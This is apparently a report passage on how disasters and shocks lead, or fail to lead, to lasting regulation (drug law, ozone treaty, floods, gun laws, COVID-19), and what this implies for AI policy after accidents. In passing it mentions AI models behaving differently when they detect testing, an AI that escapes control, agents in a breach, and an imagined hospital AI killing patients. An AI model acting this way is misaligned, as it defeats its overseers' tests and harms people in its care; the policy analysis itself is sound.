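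The United States largely escaped the thalidomide disaster. Under a 1938 law, companies had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA doctor who handled the application for thalidomide, thought the evidence was poor and kept asking for more. Meanwhile, the American company gave about 2.5 million tablets to more than a thousand doctors to try on patients, which the law allowed with almost no supervision. The FDA later counted 17 affected children in the country.

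Congress was already debating drugs before any of this became public. Senator Estes Kefauver, a Democrat from Tennessee, opened hearings on drug prices in December 1959 and introduced a bill in April 1961. The bill would have required companies to prove that their drugs worked and to license their patents to competitors after three years. The industry fought it, and in June 1962 opponents on the Senate Judiciary Committee, with help from President Kennedy's officials, removed most of what Kefauver wanted.

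Kefauver's staff then told a reporter about Kelsey. On 15 July, nearly eight months after thalidomide had left the German market, the *Washington Post* ran the story on its front page. The public was horrified at how close the country had come to a similar disaster. Kennedy asked for a stronger bill, and the Senate passed one unanimously in August. He signed it on 10 October, 87 days after the article. The case fits Kingdon's theory unusually well, because the disaster had already happened when the bill was failing in June, and a policy entrepreneur with a draft ready then turned that disaster into a policy window.

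The Drug Amendments of 1962 made four main changes:

- A company has to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug does what the company claims.
- The FDA has to approve a drug before it goes on sale. Previously an application took effect automatically if the agency did not object in time.
- Companies have to notify the FDA before testing a drug on people, and doctors generally need the patients' consent.
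- Companies have to report side effects, follow manufacturing standards and mention risks when they advertise to doctors.

The most important change, requiring proof that a drug works, had little to do with the harm. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so that requirement would not have stopped it. Kelsey had kept it off the market using the 1938 safety rule. The controls on drug trials were much more relevant to the American cases, because most of the affected families had got the tablets through trials. But the new law did not require tests for harm to a fetus, and the FDA did not issue detailed guidance on such tests until 1966. Congress never revived Kefauver's patent proposal, which the industry had hated most.

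The law has been very durable. The FDA used it to review more than 3,000 products already on sale and found about a third ineffective, and other countries adopted similar rules. It also had a drawback. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs each year had fallen by more than half, and blamed the amendments. Others replied that the number had begun to fall before 1962 and had fallen in other countries too. Deaths among patients waiting for a drug are hard to count, as are deaths from coal smoke.

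West Germany had thousands of thalidomide victims, far more than the United States, but it did not pass a comparably strict drug law until 1976, after the United States had done so. The scale of harm did not determine which government acted first.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, they survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, gives it up to a loose oxygen atom, and can then react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy many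 thousands of ozone molecules this way.

Many Americans stopped buying CFC sprays before anyone had measured damage to the ozone layer, even though the industry called the idea that CFCs would harm it speculation. One large manufacturer stopped using the gases in 1975, and in 1978 the government banned them from nearly all spray cans. Sweden, Norway and Canada took similar steps. Replacing CFCs in sprays was cheap because other propellants and simple pumps worked almost as well. The European Community, whose chemical companies exported CFCs, agreed only to cap its production capacity and cut CFC use in sprays by 30 percent.

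Interest then faded, partly because the American ban made many people think the problem was solved, while other uses of CFCs kept growing. By 1984 the US National Academy of Sciences expected an eventual ozone loss of only 2 to 4 percent, far less than it had predicted in 1979. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its search for substitutes. A few governments and the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) went on negotiating, and on 22 March 1985 they produced the Vienna Convention. It committed countries to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs, although they agreed to keep working on a protocol that might set them.

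Eight weeks after the Vienna Convention was signed, three British scientists reported that October ozone levels over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 percent since the 1970s. No model had predicted a loss like this. The convention could not have been a result of the discovery, although AI Impacts lists it as one.

#### How much did the hole move the negotiators?

The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999, gave poorer countries ten more years, and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The agreement does not seem to have depended on the ozone hole, whose cause scientists did not yet know. Some blamed unusual winds or solar activity. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates had deliberately left the hole out of their discussions and relied on the general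 theory that CFCs destroy ozone. The aircraft measurements that tied the hole to chlorine became public two weeks after the signing.

Benedick had a reason to present the treaty as a triumph of foresight, and delegates who kept the hole off the agenda could still have worried about it. Colour images of the hole, on television since 1986, made inaction harder to defend. The hole probably helped governments that already wanted limits. Its clearest effect came after scientists had explained it. In March 1988 DuPont promised to stop making CFCs, days after an expert panel confirmed that CFCs were causing the hole, and in 1990 governments agreed to eliminate them by 2000 and to pay poorer countries' costs.

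Industry had begun to change its position before that. In 1986 DuPont accepted the need for international limits and said substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. So governments signed before all the substitutes were ready. American companies had already given up CFC sprays, and a lawsuit was forcing their government to consider further rules at home, so they preferred a treaty that would also bind European competitors. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, and the company was well placed to sell whatever replaced them.

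UNEP and the Vienna Convention gave the negotiators a place to meet, and the Montreal Protocol let them tighten the limits as the science improved. Every country has since joined the protocol, and the world has phased out about 99 percent of the substances it covers. Scientists expect the Antarctic ozone hole to close around the 2060s.

### What the lasting responses had in common

These histories suggest four conditions under which a shock leads to rules that last.

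| Response | Clear cause? | Available remedy? | Prepared proposal? | Manageable cost to the powerful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactor safety rules, from 1979 | Yes | Yes | Partly: Congress had funded resident inspectors in 1977 | Mostly: utilities could pass on many costs |
| Accident-warning treaty, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes: IAEA guidelines | Yes |
| German nuclear exit, 2011 | Yes, though Germany has no tsunamis | Partly: other power stations | Yes: 2002 law | No |
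| US drug law, 1962 | Yes | Yes: controlled trials | Yes: Kefauver's bill | Yes, without the patent rules |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Mostly: the hole was still unexplained | Partly: substitutes on the way | Yes: years of UNEP talks | Yes |

A prepared proposal has the best record. In every case officials had at least part of the answer before the shock, and in four of the five they had nearly all of it. This supports drafting AI laws early. Kefauver's bill is a warning, though, because only the parts that the industry could accept survived.

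Germany shows that a government can impose a heavy cost on powerful companies. Its utilities lost in 2011 because an organised movement and a rising party could threaten Merkel more than the utilities could. They sued, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them 2.4 billion euros. The condition that costs be manageable is also easy to apply in hindsight, because any cost that companies end up accepting looks manageable. DuPont fought limits on CFCs for a decade before it decided that it could profit from the limits. A forecaster would do better to watch for a large producer changing sides, as DuPont did a year before the Montreal Protocol.

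COVID-19 did vastly more harm than any of these events, yet the World Health Organization's members took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement. They adopted it in 2025 without the United States and without any strong means of enforcement. Countries disputed where the virus came from, and each government had strong reasons to put its own people first.

All five responses produced rules, and they are famous partly for that reason, so we can't tell from them how often a shock that meets the four conditions leads to no new rules.

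### Where AI is similar and where it isn't

Nuclear power is the most common comparison. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for the most powerful AI. The forum post on Three Mile Island predicts that a serious AI accident would alarm the public for some of the same reasons the meltdown did, because people distrust the companies and the danger is invisible and hard to understand. It acknowledges that one case is weak evidence, and that a meltdown seems more realistic to most people than an AI that escapes control. The Hugging Face breach has since tested part of this prediction. It involved an alarming story and a distrusted company but did not visibly shift the polls, perhaps because nobody had to leave home, whereas about 140,000 people did after Three Mile Island.

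The post also predicts that government rules on a technical subject will be ineffective by default, and suggests that developers might regulate themselves better. The White House Accord's internal teams and auditors are a step towards self-regulation. But INPO had advantages that the Accord lacks. American utilities mostly had local monopolies, so they could share what went wrong without helping a competitor, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers. INPO also sent its own inspectors to every member, while each AI company will choose its own auditor.

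New drugs need approval before release, and at a Senate hearing in May 2023 the psychologist Gary Marcus asked for a similar safety review of AI. Like the 1962 drug law, the AI Kill Switch Act predated the accident that its sponsors used to promote it, and fits that accident imperfectly. The testing is harder to copy. A drug has a fixed formula and a stated use, so a trial can compare patients who take it with those who don't. A general-purpose AI model has no single use, and it may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. The FDA also had 24 years of experience reviewing the safety of new drugs by 1962, whereas the American government's power over new AI models is a few months old and rests on requests and export rules.

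The ozone treaty is the most attractive precedent for anyone who wants a global limit on AI, and probably the least similar case. The CFC and AI industries both have only a few leading producers, which makes a deal easier to negotiate and check. But refrigerators work as well with a different gas, whereas nobody has a safer substitute that does everything advanced AI does. CFCs made up 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, while AI is the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic. No government expected CFCs to help it win a war. The protocol's design may be easier to copy than the political conditions that produced it. Governments started with a partial cut they could accept and agreed to review it later, so they already had a treaty to strengthen when the bad news about the ozone hole arrived.

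## What studies of many disasters and shocks find

Historians remember Three Mile Island, thalidomide and the ozone hole partly because new rules followed them. Using such cases to estimate how often shocks lead to action is an error called selection on the outcome, because the cases were picked by how they ended. Suppose a country has 40 serious industrial accidents in a century, and people later remember most of those that led to a major law and few of the others. An estimate based on the remembered accidents would overstate how often accidents lead to major laws.

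| What followed | Accidents | Still remembered |
|---|---|---|
| A major law | 8 | 6 |
| No major law | 32 | 4 |
| Total | 40 | 10 |

Six of the ten remembered accidents led to a law, so a historian who studied only those would put the rate at 60 percent. The true rate is 8 in 40, or 20 percent. Studying the ten more closely would not correct this estimate, because it would still leave out the 30 forgotten accidents, 28 of which led to no law.

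The same error makes it hard to tell what causes a lasting response. In the nuclear, drug and ozone cases, officials had at least part of the answer ready before every lasting response. That preparation may not explain why the responses lasted, because officials may also have had drafts ready before many accidents that were forgotten.

Ten of the 12 entries in AI Impacts' catalogue of warning signs list some new policy or rule as a result. The group was collecting examples, so this proportion doesn't estimate how often warnings work. *The evolution logic and optimisation strategies of China's emergency management system*, which covers 1949 to 2023, includes an event only if, among other things, the event "directly led to a major policy agenda shift". This method is sensible for studying how disasters change policy, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

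### How often disasters change policy

A better method is to choose events by their size before looking at what followed. Glaus, Gavilano and Ingold (2024), in *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?*, did this for Switzerland. They listed every flood from 1848 to 2020 that passed fixed thresholds for rarity, danger, and either damage or geographical spread, then looked for changes in the basic idea behind Swiss flood policy.

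They credit three of the 13 floods on the list with helping to change that idea. After the flood of 1868, the national government took over river engineering from local authorities. After 1987, a new law put land-use planning ahead of walls and channels. After 2005, officials combined planning with better warnings and emergency preparation. Someone who read only about these three floods would think that great floods always transform Swiss policy, but the other ten did not.

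The count of three is open to dispute. Glaus and colleagues counted only major changes, and some of the other floods led to smaller ones. But federal agencies had already adopted, in guidelines from 2001, much of the approach that Glaus and colleagues associate with the 2005 flood. Even in the clearer cases, the main law came nine years after the 1868 flood and four years after the 1987 flood, so anyone who judged either flood's effect after twelve months would have concluded that it had not led to major change.

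The three floods that changed policy were also the three most expensive of the 13. If damage had no bearing on policy change, the chance of this would be 1 in 286. But Glaus and colleagues relied partly on histories to decide which floods had changed policy, and historians may be more likely to credit a change to an expensive flood. Deaths made no clear difference. The 1910 flood killed 27 people and led only to minor revisions, while the 1987 flood killed eight and did change policy.

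High damage alone was not enough to change policy. When each of the three floods struck, an organised group or a federal agency already wanted the change. The Swiss Forestry Association, for example, had long blamed deforestation for flooding, but politicians ignored it until 1868. Damage and existing pressure together did not always lead to change either. In 1978, environmental groups were already pressing for land-use planning when a flood did 930 million francs of damage, but the following year's planning law did not cover floods.

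Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, examined a similar question using data from 85 countries. Governments in a United Nations programme had rated their own progress on 22 activities, such as early warning, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers calculated how much each country's average score changed between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015. They compared this change with the country's disasters in 2007–2011, using the number of events, deaths, people affected and economic losses. They measured these disasters against the country's own long-term average, because a storm that is routine in one country would be a shock in another.

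About three-quarters of the governments reported progress, but those with unusually bad disasters reported no more than the others, and if anything slightly less. This held for all four measures, and after adjusting for income, starting scores and type of disaster. Japan's economic losses, including those from the 2011 tsunami, were 3.4 times its average, but its score did not change. Chile's losses were 5.5 times its average, and its score rose by 0.85, the second-largest rise in the study. The largest rise was in Swaziland, where disasters had affected fewer people than usual.

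The study by Nohrstedt and colleagues could have missed some real effects. Officials may judge their own preparations more harshly after a disaster, which would hide an improvement. If a government reformed in 2008 after a disaster in 2007, the reform would have raised its score for the first period and so counted as part of the starting point. The scores also cover only policy on natural hazards. Japan scored zero even though it had shut down its nuclear reactors after the tsunami. The study is therefore good evidence that worse disasters do not reliably lead to more preparation, but weaker evidence that disasters have no effect.

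Smaller governments may respond more to deaths. Oregon State University's *Natural disasters must be deadly to prompt local climate policy change* describes a study of 15 extreme weather events in the United States between 2012 and 2017, which found that local policy change depended on a combination of factors, including deaths, sustained news coverage and how unusual the event was. In Switzerland, newspapers and parliament paid little attention to the 1987 flood, but policy still changed. Swiss flood policy is largely technical work that specialists do out of public view, so they may not need a public outcry to act. AI policy is only partly made this way, since officials wrote the June 2026 testing arrangements mostly in private but members of Congress proposed their bills in public.

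### When a shock moves policy the other way

In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) examined what American states did after mass shootings between 1989 and 2014. They counted incidents in which at least four people died, leaving out gang crime and most family killings. Their data covered 20,409 gun bills, of which 3,199 became law. They estimated the effect of a shooting by comparing the change in the state where it happened with the change in other states over the same period, so that they would not mistake a national trend for an effect of the shooting.

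A mass shooting raised the number of new gun bills in the state where it happened by about 15 percent in the following year, or 2.4 bills in an average state. Mass shootings account for only 0.13 percent of American gun deaths. The researchers roughly estimate that each death in a mass shooting had as much effect on new bills as about 125 ordinary gun murders.

Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of enacted laws that loosened gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a mass shooting. Luca and colleagues found no significant effect on laws that tightened restrictions, or on any gun laws in states where Democrats controlled the legislature. Policy in Republican states therefore moved in the direction the party in power already favoured, contrary to the common complaint that nothing changes after a mass shooting.

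*Sticking to One's Guns* (Yousaf, 2021) found that Republicans lost 1.7 percentage points of the vote in counties where a mass shooting occurred. A loss of that size in one county seldom changes who controls a state legislature. Supporters of gun rights were also far better organised than supporters of gun control, whose groups had less than a tenth as many members as the National Rifle Association.

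The result about tighter laws is the least certain. The people who classified the laws disagreed about nearly half of them, and Luca and colleagues used only the 37 percent that both readers agreed had tightened or loosened the rules. Shootings that killed ten or more people did seem to lead to tighter laws under both parties, but there were 11 such cases. The researchers found no significant effects in neighbouring states, but their method can't detect a national reaction. For example, Maryland passed a strict gun law in 2013 after a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, several states away, and the study's estimates would not include that law as a response to the shooting.

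A legislature can both tighten and loosen the law in response to the same shock. In March 2018, weeks after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida's Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21. The next year it allowed more teachers to carry guns. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that advocates of gun control were becoming better organised and would have specific policies ready after future shootings. More than 400 cities and towns had already passed resolutions against enforcing new gun restrictions.

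A government can also respond on a huge scale to the wrong problem. Birkland, in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009), argues that the United States did this when it reorganised emergency management after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Rescue work in New York and at the Pentagon had gone reasonably well, and the more obvious failures were in intelligence and security. Congress nevertheless moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) into a new department focused mainly on terrorism, but left the most important intelligence agencies out of it. FEMA paid less attention to natural disasters, and in 2005 it handled Hurricane Katrina badly. The reorganisation explains only part of that failure, because FEMA's decline had begun before the attacks and Katrina might have overwhelmed any agency.

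### How long attention lasts

Public opinion can shift sharply after a shock and then move most of the way back. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who wanted stricter gun laws rose from about 43 percent in 2011 to 58 percent just after the Sandy Hook shooting in December 2012. By October 2013 it had fallen to 49 percent. Support for nuclear power recovered even faster after Three Mile Island, though it later fell again.

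Press attention depends greatly on the kind of disaster. Birkland, in *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), counted stories in the *New York Times* from January 1990 to October 2002. All but 13 of the 376 hurricane stories were about a particular storm that had struck or was on its way, while 210 of the 345 earthquake stories were not about a recent earthquake. Many of those 210 discussed the chance of a larger future earthquake or the risk to a nuclear plant. Scientists and engineers gave reporters something to write about between earthquakes, and AI researchers do the same between accidents by publishing test results and warnings.

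Expert attention to a hazard does not guarantee that anyone prepares for it. Birkland describes how officials and residents concentrate on relief and rebuilding after a disaster, when interest in safer building rules is lowest even though it is the best time to adopt them. Politicians also get more credit for sending aid quickly than for preventing damage, because nobody sees the damage that was prevented. From 1988 to mid-1996, the main federal grants for reducing future damage came to less than 2 percent of spending on general disaster relief. A later study that Birkland cites found that each dollar spent on reducing future damage saved four dollars.

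*Lessons We Don't Learn*, a study of how emergency responders repeat mistakes, finds that they identify lessons fairly easily but that the lessons tend to be "isolated and perishable". In AI, the equivalent of disaster relief would be repairing the hacked systems and adding a filter for the particular trick that worked. Companies would do that anyway, and it might satisfy the public without making the next model safer.

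Europe's response to the 2003 heatwave is an encouraging exception. The heat killed more than 70,000 people, and countries created plans to prevent a repeat. According to *The global costs of extreme weather that are attributable to climate change*, France introduced a warning system triggered by three days of persistently high temperatures, with responses that can include cool rooms and a public helpline. Such plans are cheap, and no industry loses much from them.

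### COVID-19 as a warning

COVID-19 killed millions of people and disrupted life in almost every country, so few warnings could have reached more people. In April 2020, 45 percent of Americans told Gallup that the coronavirus was the country's most important problem, but by the end of 2022 only a few percent did.

Governments spent far more on the COVID-19 emergency than on preparing for the next pandemic. The EU created an authority for health emergencies in 2021. The US Congress created a permanent White House office for pandemics in December 2022, but it had few or no staff by mid-2025. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type developed fastest against COVID-19. The world gained knowledge, and vaccine makers could probably respond faster now, but governments let much of the preparation lapse within five years.

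*Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses the lack of a ban on gain-of-function research after the pandemic. In this research, scientists make viruses deadlier or more contagious in order to study them. Biosecurity experts had worried about laboratory leaks for years before the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance that such work had killed millions should have been enough to ban the riskiest kind, especially since few researchers do it and its benefits have been negligible. As of August 2025, the research continued largely without restriction worldwide, although the United States was moving to end public funding for it.

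COVID-19 is a hard test of whether a disaster can serve as a warning about laboratory safety. Nobody could establish where the virus came from, people who thought it had spread from animals saw less reason to restrict laboratories, and the question became partisan. The general failure to prepare for pandemics is more worrying, because better vaccines and earlier detection would help wherever the next virus comes from. An AI disaster could lead to a similar partisan dispute if experts disagree about its cause.

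### What carries over to AI

The size of a disaster is a poor guide to the size of the response, and this is the finding most likely to apply to AI. AI cases already show it, since the hacking of Mexican government agencies did far more harm than the Hugging Face breach but led to much less action in Washington. Organised groups and the party in power probably matter in responses to AI too, and nothing about AI makes legislators less likely to use a crisis to do what they already wanted.

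Natural disasters are more familiar than AI accidents. Governments have agencies, budgets and routines for floods, so they learn little from another one. New laws can also reduce the demand for change. When a flood hit half of the Swiss cantons in 1876, politicians reacted cautiously because they thought recent and forthcoming legislation had dealt with the problem. An AI accident can show officials something they had not believed possible, and they have few existing rules to cite as a reason not to act.

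Unlike earthquakes, AI accidents also have an identifiable company to blame, such as OpenAI, and Congress can summon its head to a hearing. Birkland's comparison of different kinds of disaster suggests that having someone to blame only sometimes helps bring about policy change. The Exxon Valdez spill, which ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress, had an oil company to blame and did highly visible damage. Three Mile Island also had an owner to blame, but the damage was hard to see and the two sides of the nuclear debate were already far apart, so the policy results were less concrete. A company can also defend itself by hiring lobbyists and offering its own account of what went wrong.

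That account may support building more AI. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies could reply that the world needs stronger AI to defend against pandemics, or that a smarter model would have noticed the terrorist's trick. They also expect any survivable accident to come from a fairly weak system, so people could treat it as irrelevant to superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares, who favour halting the development of superintelligence, described the response to earlier warning signs as "a collective shrug". That was a fair description in August 2025, but the American government forced two models offline less than a year later.

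### Why AI might provoke more action than the averages suggest

The best argument that AI would provoke more action is based on the June 2026 intervention, when officials acted within days of a report about weak safeguards, before anyone had been hurt. Most studies of disasters measure what governments do after people have died or lost their homes. If officials respond this quickly to a demonstration, they might do much more after an AI system kills people. They would also have advantages that flood planners rarely have: a public that already says it wants AI to slow down, only a handful of companies to regulate, and bills from both parties.

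AI is also unlikely to fade from the news as hurricanes do, because companies keep releasing stronger models and several accidents could happen within a few years. Suppose each serious accident has a 20 percent chance of leading to a binding limit on AI. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of five accidents leads to a limit is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. Each accident might also raise the chance for the next, as the public and officials come to see a pattern.

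The argument makes a strong case that governments would act, but a weaker one about what they would do. The officials who intervened in June were also trying to protect an American lead, and the Hugging Face breach produced only a voluntary agreement. A deadly accident could lead them to spend more on AI for defence, much as Republican legislatures responded to shootings by making guns easier to carry. The outcomes of five accidents also would not be independent. If the same fear of losing to China blocks a binding limit every time, the chance of getting one could stay close to 20 percent even after five accidents.

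## Strategies that count on a wake-up moment

A serious AI accident would probably prompt some response from the American government, but studies of other disasters give little reason to expect that the response would fit the danger. People who want safer AI have to decide before an accident how to spend their time and money. Most of their proposals are versions of four plans, and many organisations combine them.

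### Waiting, preparing, demonstrating or doing without

A group can save its money and political favours until a shock makes people ready to listen, then use them quickly. If a dollar spent just after a shock does three times as much good as a dollar spent today, waiting is the better choice when the chance of a shock coming in time is more than one in three. At a 70 percent chance, a saved dollar does as much good on average as 2.1 dollars (3 × 0.7) spent now. But money probably does more good after a shock only if somebody has already drafted a law and got to know the officials who could use it, and a group that saved everything would have paid for neither.

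A group can instead prepare proposals and institutions before a shock, as in the plan to keep a draft law ready. This costs money now, and some of the work will go out of date if the shock is slow to come, though a good draft can occasionally pass without a shock.

Researchers can also test models for dangerous abilities, publish what goes wrong, or demonstrate an attack under controlled conditions, so that officials recognize the danger before anyone is hurt. An insider who speaks out may have the same effect. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, repeats a Semafor report that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a bipartisan AI safety bill in September 2026. Semafor's anonymous sources said the main motive was researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. If they are right, the resignation moved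 some senators more than the Hugging Face breach did, though the breach had been in the news for weeks by then and probably contributed too.

The remaining plan is to act as if no useful shock will come. Its supporters do technical research, press companies to change, and push for whatever laws today's legislators will accept. Assuming no useful shock is sensible for planning, but treating that assumption as a prediction is sleepwalk bias. The plan also means asking for support now, when few voters rank AI among their main concerns.

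### Will there be a clear alarm?

The best-known argument against waiting for a wake-up moment is Eliezer Yudkowsky's October 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. It starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10 percent of the time. In five of eight groups of three students, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough.

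Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened, so each person stays calm and takes the others' calm as a sign that all is well. A fire alarm breaks the deadlock because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He argued that no advance in AI would do the same for artificial general intelligence. AlphaGo might have been smoke, but anyone could reply that Go had turned out to be easier than people thought, as many had said about chess in 1997. Experts cannot settle the matter either. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. The choice, in a line that MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes from the essay, is to "either act despite that, or not act". (MIRI is the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded.)

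The essay also argues that people who propose to wait are procrastinating unless they have a schedule of what to start and when. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would arrive in thirty years, people might reasonably leave some preparations until later, but they would plan when to begin each one.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts (2021) disagrees about how alarms work. She points out that people often ignore real fire alarms, and that in a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people with calm companions stayed put while an alarm rang. Concern about the ozone layer and early genetic engineering grew without any single event that made it respectable. Evidence built up, people argued, and a few risked embarrassment by speaking first. Grace tentatively accepts that fear of looking foolish makes people act too slowly, but she doesn't think it stops them from acting.

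Events since 2017 support Grace's view that people will act, but also Yudkowsky's view that they won't agree on the danger. Hundreds of researchers and executives made the worry respectable by signing the 2023 statement on extinction, without an accident having to happen first, and American officials took models offline in 2026. Yet no advance or accident has ended the argument about how dangerous AI is. Yudkowsky could also say that none of these actions came close to what the danger requires. That may be true, but it's a different complaint from saying that people won't act.

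Grace's most practical observation is that people build alarms, deciding in advance how much smoke should set one off and what everyone should then do. A person who writes a cautious rule long before an emergency doesn't look scared, and neither do the people who later follow it.

### Would governments respond well?

Nate Soares, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, argued for pessimism in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, posting as So8res (2022). In early 2021 he had urged effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, to work on pandemic policy as practice for AI. He thought a ban on gain-of-function research should be far easier to achieve than limits on AI, because only a handful of scientists wanted to do the research and governments were paying for much of it. By October 2022, he wrote, the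 effort had achieved "approximately nothing". Anyone who expects governments to behave sensibly after an AI accident therefore has to explain why good advice would influence them so much more than it did after COVID-19.

Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a government can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one, and that COVID-19 is a single example. He suggested perhaps a 10 percent chance that governments would behave sensibly about AI. Another reader in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* listed successes that Soares had left out, including the Y2K repairs and the Nunn–Lugar programme, which helped former Soviet states secure and destroy weapons. These successes show that governments can act well, but a further comment suggests AI may be different, citing the researcher Anders Sandberg's finding that things are easy to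 ban as long as nobody really wants them. Armies had found chemical weapons of little use and manufacturers could replace CFCs, but almost everyone wants more capable AI.

Soares may also have judged the effort too early. A commenter who works on policy said that campaigners normally allow six to ten years for a major law, and Soares was writing less than two years after giving his advice. American policy later changed. Wain-Hobson, a virologist who had campaigned for rules on dangerous gain-of-function research, writes in *Caring, the problem within* that the rules took 13 years and came from an unexpected source, an executive order by President Trump. Wain-Hobson adds that Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia have not followed.

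The pandemic may have helped to produce a restriction on gain-of-function research, but only after about five years and a change of government, and only in one country. That would have been too late and too narrow for a planner who needed a worldwide ban within two years. It is also unclear whether the restriction was a good one. Before the order, Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reported researchers' fears that badly calibrated rules would leave the United States less prepared for future outbreaks.

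Other critics thought Soares was discussing the wrong audience. Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, two AI safety researchers, wrote that they had mainly hoped a warning shot would change the behaviour of AI companies. Thomas Larsen, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, put the chance of a warning shot below 10 percent, the chance that it would shift resources towards safety at 80 percent, and the chance that the shift would be enough at 70 percent, for a combined chance of less than 6 percent. After a warning shot, he expected OpenAI to move most of its resources into alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Another commenter doubted this and offered to bet. The Hugging Face breach was a fair test of the disagreement, and so far the doubter looks right. OpenAI tightened its controls and accepted slower research, but it announced nothing close to what Larsen had predicted.

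### Would people understand what they saw?

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks an accident teaches people very little unless they already have a framework for interpreting it. She imagines an AI system that runs hospital equipment and kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it calculates that this will reduce suffering and cost. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and lawyers offer other explanations. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has moved on. Elmore contrasts this with her own reaction to ChatGPT. She knew enough about language and computing to see what it implied, and within months she had left her job to campaign, while most people who tried it had no such framework and simply used it.

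The breach partly supports this. The first people to respond were mostly researchers who had expected something like it and legislators who had already drafted bills. But most Americans were already telling pollsters that AI should slow down, which is close to the simple framework Elmore wants them to have. The breach did not visibly make them care more. A framework may help people interpret an accident without making it matter more to them than prices or healthcare.

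In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even the engineers would learn too little from a warning shot. They are replying to people who hope AI will become safer as aviation did, through the investigation of each crash. They compare AI with the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts. NASA understood every component of the spacecraft, so it could trace the fire to probable causes such as worn wiring near a leaky coolant pipe, and six of its seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. AI companies train their models rather than assembling them from known parts, and when a model misbehaves, they usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare. The outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face breach reconstructed the agents' actions in great detail, which is useful, but they could not identify a faulty part and replace it.

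Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless see some hope in a small disaster, and they cite the Iraq war as a precedent. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. Politicians who were ready might similarly use a minor AI accident to ban superintelligence. The example shows how much preparation can achieve, but it can work for anyone, including a company that sells AI for defence and has its own proposal ready.

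This uncertainty about whether governments will respond well or badly is the best argument for preparing. Preparation would be wasted if either response were certain, so it is worth most when the outcome could go either way, as it usually could in the cases so far. The argument is weaker if opponents prepare just as hard, because some of the effort on each side then cancels out.

### False alarms, and hoping for harm

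People who issue warnings have to decide how many false alarms to accept. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 new AI models are dangerous, and a test flags 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 10 percent of the safe ones. It will flag 45 dangerous models and 95 safe ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms will be false. Delaying every flagged model means about three delays for each dangerous model caught, which is worthwhile if a dangerous model would do far more damage than a delay. But if officials tire of false alarms and start to ignore half of all alarms, they will catch only 22 or 23 dangerous models.

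The disruption caused by a response therefore matters as much as the accuracy of the alarm. Yudkowsky could not remember a fire alarm that had signaled a real fire, yet people keep leaving buildings because a few minutes outside is a small inconvenience. The directive on Fable 5 was much more disruptive, since it took the model away from every user for nearly three weeks. A regulator with a milder option, such as having a model slowed down for two days, can tolerate more false alarms.

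False alarms are also hard to tell from warnings that worked. The Y2K bug did little damage because programmers fixed it, and people still cite it as needless panic. OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2 looked overblown for years, and then people used later models in most of the ways those warnings had described. Anyone who issues a warning should say by when the danger is likely to appear and what would show that the warning was wrong.

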